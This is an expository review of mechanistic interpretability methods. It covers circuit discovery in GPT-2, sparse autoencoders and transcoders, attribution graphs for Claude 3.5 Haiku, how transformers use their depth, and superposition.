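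*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) lists approximation errors and the need for non-zero gradients as weaknesses of existing methods. It proposes equations that separate each component's contribution without further training. Researchers who do use gradients can use the estimates to identify components that seem important, then confirm them with real patches.

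### The indirect-object circuit and ACDC

Wang and colleagues developed path patching to explain how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. They worked backwards from the output, looking first for attention heads that affected it directly, then for heads that affected those.

They found that early and middle layers contain heads that detect the repetition of "John". Four later heads, which they call S-inhibition heads, use this information to turn the name movers' attention away from "John". The name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, including some that lower the score of the correct name.

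To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average output across similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. The circuit kept a logit difference of 3.10 between the right and wrong names, 87 percent of the full model's 3.56. This comparison measures faithfulness, or how well the circuit performs the task without the rest of the model. It covers only attention, because the researchers left the MLPs intact. The model could not do the task when all MLPs after the first layer were removed.

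A faithful circuit can still omit parts that the model uses. Removing all the name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5 percent, because backup heads took over. The researchers therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether performance changed equally in both. It changed equally when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the sets that produced the largest gaps between the two, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's logit difference.

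Knowing the circuit helped Wang and colleagues predict a failure. The heads rely on repetition to find the wrong name, so the researchers inserted a sentence that repeated "Mary" as well. The model then gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" in 23 percent of cases, up from 0.7 percent. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

Finding the circuit took a long series of manual experiments. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated this search in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts at the output and moves backwards through the network's connections. At each connection, it substitutes the value from a corrupted prompt and uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the reduced network's output probabilities depart from the full model's.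 If the substitution raises the divergence by less than a threshold τ, ACDC removes the connection permanently. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit.

One test task was to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small. All 68 belonged to a circuit that other researchers had found by hand, and ACDC recovered all five types of component in that circuit. The method was less reliable elsewhere. On two tiny transformers that implement known programs, it did poorly when it replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. In one case, the order in which it tested connections affected the result.

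The indirect-object task remains a common test bed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because GPT-2 small fails on some prompts (it got 79.7 percent right) and because the one-token answers are easy to score. The task is now so well known that an AI agent that "discovers" its circuit may be recalling it, which is a problem for research on automated interpretability. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a GPT-5 response that describes the name movers and S-inhibition heads and refers to published work, which it wrongly credits to Anthropic.

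### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Researchers can explain a circuit of attention heads only as well as they can explain each head. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things, and that some representations may extend over several layers. Superposition is one likely reason. Researchers therefore train a separate small network to break activations into features that are easier to label.

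A sparse autoencoder receives an activation x and tries to reproduce it from a few active features:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder W_enc computes the strength of each feature, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The decoder W_dec stores one direction per feature, so the reconstruction x̂ is a weighted sum of directions plus a constant. There are usually many more features than dimensions in x. In a common version, training minimizes

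‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

while the length of each decoder direction stays fixed. The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second, the sparsity penalty, charges for every active feature. If activating a feature would reduce the squared error by 0.3 but add 0.5 to the penalty, training tends to turn it off. A larger λ leaves fewer active features per token but a worse reconstruction. The penalty gives the autoencoder a reason to find directions that each account for a lot on the inputs where they are active, and many of these directions turn out to match recognizable concepts.

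Sparsity doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder's features are the ones the model uses. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Good scores on those tests are therefore weak evidence that training has found meaningful directions.

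Another limitation of autoencoders is that they describe states, whereas a circuit has to describe the computation between states. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that each autoencoder feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, so following a feature through an MLP means accounting for each neuron's nonlinear function. A transcoder avoids this by learning to predict the MLP's output from its input, again through a few active features, and can then stand in for the MLP.

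Cross-layer transcoders extend the idea across several layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

| Method | Input | What it reconstructs |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | An activation at one point | The same activation |
| Transcoder | The input to one MLP | The output of that MLP |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The residual stream at every layer | The outputs of all MLPs, using features from the same and earlier layers |

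Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, compute the features at layer l and the reconstructed MLP output ŷ as

a(l) = JumpReLU(W_enc(l) x(l))
ŷ(l) = Σ W_dec(k→l) a(k), for all layers k up to l

JumpReLU passes a value on unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns zero. The sparsity penalty for each feature is λ tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i‖ · a_i), where c is a constant, ‖W_dec,i‖ is the combined length of all the feature's decoder vectors, and a_i is the feature's activation. Without the length term, training could lower the penalty just by making activations small and decoder vectors large. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty for a very active feature is hardly larger than for a moderately active one. The total penalty is therefore closer to a count of active features than a simple sum of activations would be.

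Spreading a feature over layers makes the resulting circuits shorter. For a prompt about the capitals of Croatia and Denmark, ordinary transcoders produced a path of seven "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder represented them all with features in layer 1. But the shorter circuit could leave out real steps, since the original model may build up the signal gradually.

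### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows which features contributed to one output token on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build it in five steps:

1. Run the prompt through the original model and record which transcoder features are active.
2. Replace the MLPs with those features, and fix the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values from the original run.
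3. At each layer and position, add the difference between the true MLP output and the reconstruction. This correction is an error node. With it, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original model on this prompt.
4. Calculate how much each active feature, input token and error node contributes directly to later features and to the output.
5. Remove the nodes and connections with little influence on the output.

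Once the attention patterns and normalization factors are fixed, everything between two features is linear. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s, and w(s→t) adds up all the paths between them through the residual stream and the attention heads. A feature's input is exactly the sum of the contributions it receives. For example, if a "Texas" feature receives 3.0 from "Dallas", 0.8 from "state" and −0.3 from an error node, its input is 3.5. The feature is active if this exceeds its threshold.

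For pruning, the researchers also need to count indirect influence. They take the absolute values of the contributions and rescale them so that the inputs to each node sum to one. If A is the matrix of these values, A² gives the strength of all two-step paths, A³ that of all three-step paths, and so on. Their sum is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

I is the identity matrix. The sum ends after finitely many terms because the graph has no cycles. With the default settings, pruning cuts the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of connections by a factor of about 500, but the pruned graph explains about 20 percent less of the behaviour. It can still have hundreds of nodes, so researchers group related features by hand.

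*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. The model completed one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". It could have memorized a link between the two cities or worked out the state first. The graph contained a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin". It also contained a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model appears to use both routes at once.

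The researchers then tested the two-step route in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and the model gave other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the answer changed to Sacramento. Some replacements for "Texas" that were not US states needed a stronger intervention.

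Graphs can also reveal steps that are hard to guess from the answer. For 36 + 59, Haiku used parallel paths, some estimating the size of the sum and another working out its last digit. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

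Lindsey and colleagues also found signs that Haiku plans the rhyme in a couplet about a carrot, as Opus 4.6 did in later tests of natural language autoencoders. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Changing them there altered the final word, while the same change at other tokens had no effect. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed them in the rest or because the model doesn't always plan.

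### Checking a graph against the original model

The replacement model is guaranteed to match the original's output on a given prompt because the error nodes fill in whatever is missing, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. To test whether they do, researchers change a group of features in the original model and compare the effects with the graph's predictions.

Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects, so the results could not influence the labels. They usually set a group's activations to a negative multiple of their original values. A cross-layer feature affects many layers, so they held the changed values fixed over a range of layers and let the model run normally after that. Within that range, the intervention itself forces some direct effects to agree with the graph, so they treated changes in the model's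 output as the most important evidence.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graph more systematically by removing one feature and measuring the change in another. The measured changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence in the graph. When they made the same changes in the original and replacement models, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The effects diverged further over subsequent layers, more in size than in direction. An accurate account of each step can therefore still give a poor prediction many layers later.

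The successful case studies are also fairly coarse tests. The researchers usually changed several features at once, tried different layer ranges and reported the one with the largest effect. This can establish that a group of features matters in roughly the expected way, but not that every connection in the graph is correct.

### What attribution graphs leave out

Part of each computation remains in the error nodes, which have no incoming connections and no labels. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features and an average reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent, with 88 features active per token. For Haiku, the error was 21.7 percent, with 235 active features. Without error nodes, the replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. The test set excluded tokens the original predicted wrongly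 or with high confidence. Error nodes can make up most of the graph on unusual inputs. When a user asked Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

Fixing the attention patterns also means that a graph can show what information an attention head moved but not why the head attended to that position. For example, after a text that mentions "Aunt Sally", Haiku completes a later "Aunt" with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer but omits the step that matched the two occurrences of "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt without showing how the model identified 1945 as correct. The indirect-object circuit would pose the same problem, because its S-inhibition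 heads work by changing where the name movers attend.

Graphs normally show only active features, so they can also miss computations that depend on keeping a feature off. In Haiku, features for known people suppress features that represent being unable to answer. Ameisen and colleagues found this by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and including features active in either prompt. Without such a comparison, a researcher would have to search millions of inactive features.

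The features can be too narrow. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during" and found no single feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders tend to divide concepts even more finely, which reduces reconstruction error but gives researchers more features to group by hand.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, the published account covered only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic reported in its summary of the research that the work took a few hours per prompt, even for prompts of only tens of words. Modern reasoning models write thousands of words before answering, so tracing a whole answer by hand at this rate is impractical.

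### Wider use and new units of analysis

Researchers can now use these methods without access to Claude. In May 2025, Anthropic released tools for open-weight models. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), a later workshop paper, describes the software library. Given a model with trained transcoders, *circuit-tracer* computes the graph and lets users test it by setting features to chosen values. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues have also published replications and extensions by researchers from five organizations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind.

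Training the transcoders still takes a lot of computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on an Nvidia H100 processor for the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, and about 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version. The second estimate also assumes more features and more training text. Once trained, the transcoders work for any number of prompts.

The Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders work on larger models, including Opus 4.5 and 4.6, but they do not map the connections between features. Their success therefore doesn't mean that researchers can trace a computation in these models in the detail that attribution graphs gave for some Haiku prompts.

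The graphs could be extended to explain attention as well. An attention score is a product of two vectors, one from the position that receives information and one from the position that might supply it. If each vector is a sum of features, the score splits into contributions from pairs of features. Ameisen and colleagues suggest using these pairs to explain why a head attends to a certain word. But a hundred active features in each vector would give 10,000 pairs for a single score, and the relevant behaviour may be spread over several heads.

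Parameter decomposition takes a different route and splits the weights instead of the activations. It writes a weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices:

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_n

The aim is to split the weights into parts that add up to the original, so that only a few parts matter for any given input and removing the others hardly changes the output. Many splits give the same sum, so the choice among them depends on the inputs the model encounters. For example, a two-dimensional layer might return its input unchanged and receive only inputs that point along (1, 1) or (1, −1). Each input needs both parts if the matrix is split by coordinate, but only one if it is split along the two input directions, so the second split gives a simpler account of the layer.

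Since the parts add up to the model's own weights, this approach does not need a replacement model, which may compute the answer differently. Researchers can also apply it to the weights that determine attention patterns, which attribution graphs do not explain. Shi and colleagues treat it as one of four main families of methods for recovering features, alongside probes, sparse autoencoders and functional replacements such as transcoders. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues described its success as initial and limited to small-scale settings. It can be used on a finished model, whereas the alternative requires training a model with mostly zero weights so that its circuits are small from the start.

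## How the work is divided over depth

An attribution graph covers a single prompt, so to find out what layers do in general, researchers measure every layer on many texts, or remove layers and see how the output changes. Their results suggest that early, middle and late layers do different work, and that many layers in the second half of a standard transformer make small adjustments that later layers barely use.

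### Stages of inference

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, proposed that a transformer's work falls into four stages. They studied older open models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on a million tokens of text.

In the first stage, detokenization, the model combines neighbouring tokens into words and names. This is supported by the finding that attention to the previous five tokens is strongest in the early layers. In the second stage, feature engineering, the model builds representations of the text's properties. Earlier studies found that probes for places and dates become much more accurate in these layers, yet the logit lens shows little progress towards the model's final prediction.

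The third stage, prediction ensembling, starts about halfway through. Lad and colleagues multiplied each neuron's output weights by the model's output matrix, which gives the neuron's direct effect on the score of every token. "Prediction neurons" strongly raise the scores of a few tokens, and "suppression neurons" strongly lower them. Prediction neurons appear around the midpoint and are most common at about 85 percent of the depth. As their number rises, the logit lens readout moves quickly towards the final output. In the last stage, residual sharpening, suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons. The term "sharpening" is slightly misleading, since the last layers of some Pythia models make the prediction less confident.

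Lad and colleagues warn that the stages overlap and describe averages over many tokens, so individual tokens can differ. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found that when a factual answer takes several tokens, the first one needs more layers than the rest. They also found that readouts from early layers are mostly very common words, which they interpret as statistical guesses. But early states may not use the output layer's coordinates, so these words could partly be an artefact of the readout.

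Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, divide the depth into three phases and link the boundaries to one mechanism. They tested models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters:

1. **Mixing** takes up at most about the first 20 percent of the layers. Attention is spread over many positions, which the researchers measure by the entropy of the attention weights.
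2. **Compression** lasts until about 85 percent. It begins abruptly when the state of the first token, usually a marker for the start of the text, becomes enormous. Many attention heads then attend mainly to this token (an attention sink). It contributes almost nothing to their output, so they move little information between positions.
3. **Refinement** takes up the rest. The lengths of the states become more similar, and many heads attend to specific positions, such as the previous token.

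To measure compression, the researchers put the states of all tokens into a matrix X and calculate

H(X) = −Σ p_j log p_j

where p_j is the share of the matrix's total squared length that lies along its j-th main direction. Low entropy means that a few directions account for nearly everything. One very long vector is enough to cause this. If c is the squared length of the first token's state divided by the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, the largest share is at least c/(c + 1). With one state of length 1,000 and 99 of length 10, c is about 101, so a single direction accounts for at least 99 percent.

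Removing the first layer's MLP output for the first token in Llama 3 8B confirmed the link. The entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared. The drop in entropy therefore comes largely from one token, and doesn't by itself mean that the states of the other tokens have lost detail.

The best layer to read depends on the task. In these models, linear probes for classification worked best between 25 and 75 percent of the depth. Multiple-choice accuracy, read with the logit lens, stayed mostly flat until 40 to 60 percent and then rose sharply. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues credit compression for the good probe results, but the main evidence is that the two occur in the same layers. Compression may also depend on the architecture. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) found the three phases in a standard transformer but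 no clear compression phase in models with gated attention, which can reduce the output of attention heads.

### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad and colleagues also deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models and swapped neighbouring ones, without retraining. Changing the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers in Pythia. After changes to other layers, the models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original top predictions, and swapping did less damage than deleting. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* had similarly reported the year before that deleting any layer but the first barely increased perplexity.

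Residual connections offer an explanation. Two successive blocks f₁ and f₂ turn a state x into

x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x))

and in the opposite order into

x + f₂(x) + f₁(x + f₂(x))

If each block adds little compared with x, both blocks receive nearly the same input whichever runs first, so either order gives roughly x + f₁(x) + f₂(x). Deleting a block removes its term and leaves the other almost unchanged. Lad and colleagues suggest that training produces many fairly shallow paths that "vote" on the output, so losing one path rarely changes the result.

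The first layer differs from later layers because it helps embed the tokens. In Pythia, the attention and the MLP of a block run in parallel, so the first MLP's output depends only on the current token. Without the first layer, later layers get states unlike any in training. The last layers make large changes to the residual stream, and few or no layers remain to correct an error.

Newer models tolerate deletions too. *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) removed one layer at a time from Qwen3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek models and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Removing a deep layer usually changed the score little and sometimes raised it. The effect of removing layers depends on the test. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) cites an experiment by Gromov and colleagues in which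 removing half of the layers hardly affected MMLU scores but harmed performance on mathematics.

### The curse of depth

Sun and colleagues use the term "curse of depth" for the weak contribution of deep layers, and blame it on pre-normalization. In this design, which most current language models use, each block normalizes the copy of the stream that it reads and adds its output to the original:

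x(l+1) = x(l) + f(norm(x(l)))

Because of the normalization, the size of f's output doesn't grow with the stream. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives that the variance of the stream grows in proportion to the number of layers while the variance of each block's output stays constant. Suppose the stream starts with length 1 and every block adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. By the Pythagorean theorem, the stream entering block n has length √n.

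| Block | Length of incoming stream | Length added | Relative change | Change of direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 45° |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 27° |
| 25 | 5 | 1 | 20% | 11° |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 10% | 6° |

The growth also makes late blocks less sensitive to one another. The derivative of a block's output with respect to its input is the identity matrix plus a term that normalization divides by the size of the stream. As the stream grows, this term shrinks, and the block comes closer to passing its input through unchanged. In the example, the output of block 99 makes up only a tenth of block 100's input.

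Training could compensate with larger weights in later layers, but Csordás and colleagues point out that most models use weight decay, which penalizes large weights. Sun and colleagues prove only that the variance grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth.

Their evidence that normalization is responsible comes from models that normalize after adding a block's output. In BERT-Large, an older model of this type, removing deep layers did substantial damage, but removing early ones did little. They found the same contrast between two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where they normalized.

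Sun and colleagues proposed dividing the normalized input of layer l by √l, which slows the growth. This improved training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, but *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that the change did not increase the use of later layers on any of three measures. A model can therefore predict text better without spreading its work more evenly over its layers.

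The problem persists in recent experiments. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), pre-normalized models stopped improving after 256 layers and got worse at 512, while a design called DeepNet kept improving. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) studied 26 protein models and found that a subset of layers often did most of the useful computation, while the others made small refinements. Some of these models did not predict sequences from left to right, so next-token prediction cannot be the only cause.

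### Whether harder problems use more layers

Csordás and colleagues measured how much the layers of Llama 3.1 70B depend on one another by skipping a layer and recording how much the contribution of each later layer changed. Layers in the first half strongly affected later ones. Layers in the second half affected each other weakly and had almost no effect on the processing of later tokens, apart from some near the very top.

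Late layers still affected the current prediction about as much as early ones did. The MMLU results are consistent with this, because a multiple-choice test measures only which answer ranks highest, whereas Csordás and colleagues compared all the output probabilities. They conclude that the second half of the layers mainly adjusts the probabilities of the next token. The logit lens supports this, since its top five words begin to match the model's final top five at about the same depth.

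If a model solved a problem in steps, with each layer using the results of earlier ones, harder problems should engage deeper layers. To test this, the researchers computed a depth score:

d = Σ l · e_l / Σ e_l

Here e_l is the effect of skipping layer l on the processing of later tokens. In a four-layer model with effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 20/10 = 2, and with the effects reversed it is 3. The score didn't rise with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems or with the number of facts a question required the model to combine. With only 20 examples per level, the test could have missed a small effect. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) also found no increase on harder tasks or in models trained to write long chains of thought.

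Both studies averaged over all the tokens of an answer, so many easy tokens could have hidden a few hard ones. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by using questions with one-token answers. Each prompt described a chain of 2 to 10 family relations and ended with a sentence for the model to complete, such as "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's". In several of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B, the correct answer began to appear in the logit lens several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference. In patching experiments, models also generally used more layers to combine information across tokens for longer chains. Fine-tuning on the task made the adaptation to chain length clearer.

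Models don't seem to consistently use more layers as problems get harder, but the evidence doesn't support a general claim that they never do. The path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" in Claude 3.5 Haiku also shows that a model can build one result on another within a single token's computation.

A deeper model doesn't necessarily add new kinds of steps. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the states of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, which suggests that the larger model spreads a similar computation over more layers. A linear map can miss small but important differences, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

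### Grown and looped models

Deep models built in other ways divide the work differently. In depth growing, developers train a shallow model, insert copies of its middle layers, and continue training. The copies start out identical but can diverge. *From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026) compared a grown model with a standard one and two looped ones, all with 24 virtual layers. One looped model ran 4 layers six times. The other ran 4 layers once, then 4 middle layers four times, then 4 final layers once.

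| Model | Distinct layers | Virtual layers | Simple reasoning tasks (%) | Math word problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24 | 24 | 34.6 | 13.6 |
| Grown | 24 | 24 | 48.0 | 18.2 |
| Fully looped | 4 | 24 | 33.8 | 3.4 |
| Looped in the middle | 12 | 24 | 39.9 | 6.9 |
| Standard, shallow | 4 | 4 | 16.6 | 2.2 |

The reasoning tasks included copying sequences of words and following variable assignments, such as finding c from "a=3, b=8, c=a". On one variable-assignment task, the standard model's accuracy, measured with the tuned lens, levelled off earlier, while the grown and looped models kept improving into later layers. The grown and looped models also had higher depth scores, and their residual streams grew more slowly. But greater use of late layers does not guarantee better performance. The fully looped model, which had a sixth as many distinct layers as the standard one, did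 about as well on simple reasoning and far worse on word problems.

The grown and looped models also had a pattern that repeated every four layers, the size of the copied or looped block. In each group of four, one layer drew directly on the outputs of most earlier layers. Although the grown model had not been trained with looping, running a middle block of four layers again at test time increased its accuracy on some tasks, at best doubling it. The standard model rarely gained from this.

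A single layer swap in the middle of the network hurt the fully looped model considerably more than the others, both at predicting the last word of a passage and at following variable assignments. The looped model with unlooped layers at each end was about as robust as the standard and grown models. Kapl and colleagues suggest that a network needs some layers dedicated to reading the input and producing the output, which full looping does not allow. A looped layer uses the same weights on every pass, so they cannot specialize in one depth.

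### Layers and distinct steps

The number of layers is therefore a poor guide to how many distinct steps an explanation needs. In a standard model, many late layers add to the same prediction without depending much on each other, so 20 consecutive layers may amount to one round of adjustments. Researchers still have to account for what those layers add, but they can often treat them as a group, as with the "Copenhagen" features in the cross-layer transcoder.

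Counting only the 4 distinct layers of a fully looped model understates the work it does, because the same weights can have different effects when the state changes between passes. Counting all 24 virtual layers may overstate the number of different operations, but the swaps suggest that the order of these layers matters more than in a standard model. Before deciding which layers to explain together, researchers can test which steps depend on which by removing one layer's output and measuring the change in each later layer, as Csordás and colleagues did.

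## Structural properties that make deep networks hard to interpret

Grouping layers that depend little on one another shortens the description of a deep network, but each group can still be hard to explain. A state can hold more features than it has dimensions, and one feature can extend over many layers. The network may respond to an experiment in a way that hides the effect researchers want to measure.

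### Five features in two dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to compress several features into fewer dimensions than there are features. One network maps five feature values x to a two-dimensional state h = Wx, then approximates all five as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Each column of W is the direction of one feature.

How the network stored the features depended on how often they were active. When they were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was inactive 80 percent of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it arranged all five in a pentagon.

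Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the others are 144 degrees apart. If every direction has length 1, the overlaps (dot products) are cos 72° = 0.31 and cos 144° = −0.81. Reading a feature means taking the dot product of its direction with the state, so each reading also picks up part of every other active feature. This is interference:

| Active features (value 1 each) | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
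|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With only feature 1 active, ReLU removes the two negative readings. An offset b of −0.31 removes the two false positives but also lowers the correct reading from 1 to 0.69. With features 1 and 3 active, feature 2 has the highest reading even though it is inactive. With all five active, the directions cancel, so the state is indistinguishable from one with no active features.

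The arrangement is still worthwhile if such combinations are rare. If each of the five features is independently active 10 percent of the time, two or more are active together on only about 8 percent of inputs. No other arrangement of five directions of length 1 in two dimensions has less total interference. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of d(d − m)/m on the sum of squared overlaps for d features in m dimensions. For five features in two dimensions, the bound is 7.5, which the pentagon attains.

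The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Two features represented by such directions interfere very little, although many small overlaps can add up.

Superposition makes interventions less precise. Suppose only feature 3 of the pentagon is active, and a researcher erases feature 1 by subtracting the state's component in that direction. The reading for feature 3 falls from 1 to 0.35. If the model's behaviour changes, the researcher may attribute the change to feature 1, although weakening feature 3 caused it.

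Superposition can also make linear probes misleading. Shi and colleagues analyse two features stored in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is independently either 0 or 1. A ReLU readout recovers f₁ from positive values of h and f₂ from negative ones, and fails only when both features are active. If each is active 5 percent of the time, this readout explains about 95 percent of each feature's variance. The best linear readout explains 50 percent, however rare the features are. A linear probe can therefore get a mediocre score on a feature that the next layer reads quite well with its nonlinear function.

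### Storing features and computing with them

A network also has to compute new features from those it stores, which takes far more neurons than storage alone. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) considers a network that must produce m′ new features, each the logical AND of two existing ones, with its inputs, neurons and outputs all in superposition. Computing these features takes at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons, while storing them can take as few as about log m′.

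The lower bound comes from a counting argument. One architecture must be able to produce any ordered list of m′ ANDs, and only its weights determine which one. There are at least m′! such lists, since the same ANDs can appear in any order. The weights must therefore hold at least log₂(m′!) bits, or roughly m′ log₂ m′. A layer with n neurons has about n² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, n² must grow at least as fast as m′ log m′.

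For a million features, log₂(m′!) is about 18.5 million bits. At one bit per weight, a single square layer would need about 4,300 neurons to store that many bits, whereas log₂ of a million is about 20. Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes within a factor of √(log m′) of their lower bound.

The result also implies a limit on how many features a researcher would have to catalogue. A layer of n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, rather than a number exponential in n. The limit assumes, among other things, that few features are active at once. Shi and colleagues point out that it applies to an architecture that must handle every list in the family, and that one particular set of functions may need fewer neurons.

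These constructions don't show that training finds such solutions. In 2025, Braun and colleagues presented a toy model of "compressed computation" that seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. On sparse inputs, it had a lower average error than the 0.0833 per feature of a network that computed 50 of the functions perfectly and ignored the others.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced this advantage to a side effect of the design. The inputs also reached the output through a residual connection and a random embedding, which mixed them slightly. The researchers showed that the setup is equivalent to training a plain one-layer network on the target

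y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is the unintended mixing matrix. When they set M to zero, the network no longer beat the 50-function baseline on sparse inputs. A model they had trained with mixing fell back to the baseline as soon as they continued its training without it. The neurons also read and wrote mostly along the 50 strongest directions of M. A solution built from M alone reproduced the general pattern of errors but not the full advantage, so part of the model's mechanism remains unexplained.

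A later experiment gives better evidence that training can produce computation in superposition. According to Shi and colleagues, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the mixing and changed the penalty for errors. The network still handled only half of the features when trained on squared errors, but it handled all of them approximately when errors were raised to the fourth power, which penalizes large errors much more heavily. Each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron contributed to 10 to 12 features. When the researchers moved one feature's activation pattern onto another feature's neurons, the output moved to the second feature in every pair they tested. Language models learn a different task with a different loss, so neither toy model is evidence of how common such sharing is in them.

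### Features that extend over many layers

A feature written into the residual stream stays there until a later layer removes it. If researchers train a separate sparse autoencoder on the state after each layer, each autoencoder can learn the same feature again. Suppose layer 3 of a 32-layer network writes 1,000 features and later layers don't change them. The 30 autoencoders from layer 3 onwards could have 30,000 entries for those features. Counting every entry overstates how much the network represents, and a circuit drawn from them contains long chains that only link a feature to its own copies in later layers.

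Gradual computation causes a different kind of double counting. If layers 5 to 8 each supply a quarter of a feature's strength, separate dictionaries trained on each layer's MLP output find four weak features instead of one. Removing any one lowers the total by only a quarter, so a researcher testing one layer at a time might discard all four. Sharkey and colleagues conclude from studies of this kind that layers, like neurons and attention heads, are not natural units for decomposing a network. Cross-layer transcoders merge such repeated features, as with the "Copenhagen" chain, but this may hide that the feature really was built up over several layers.

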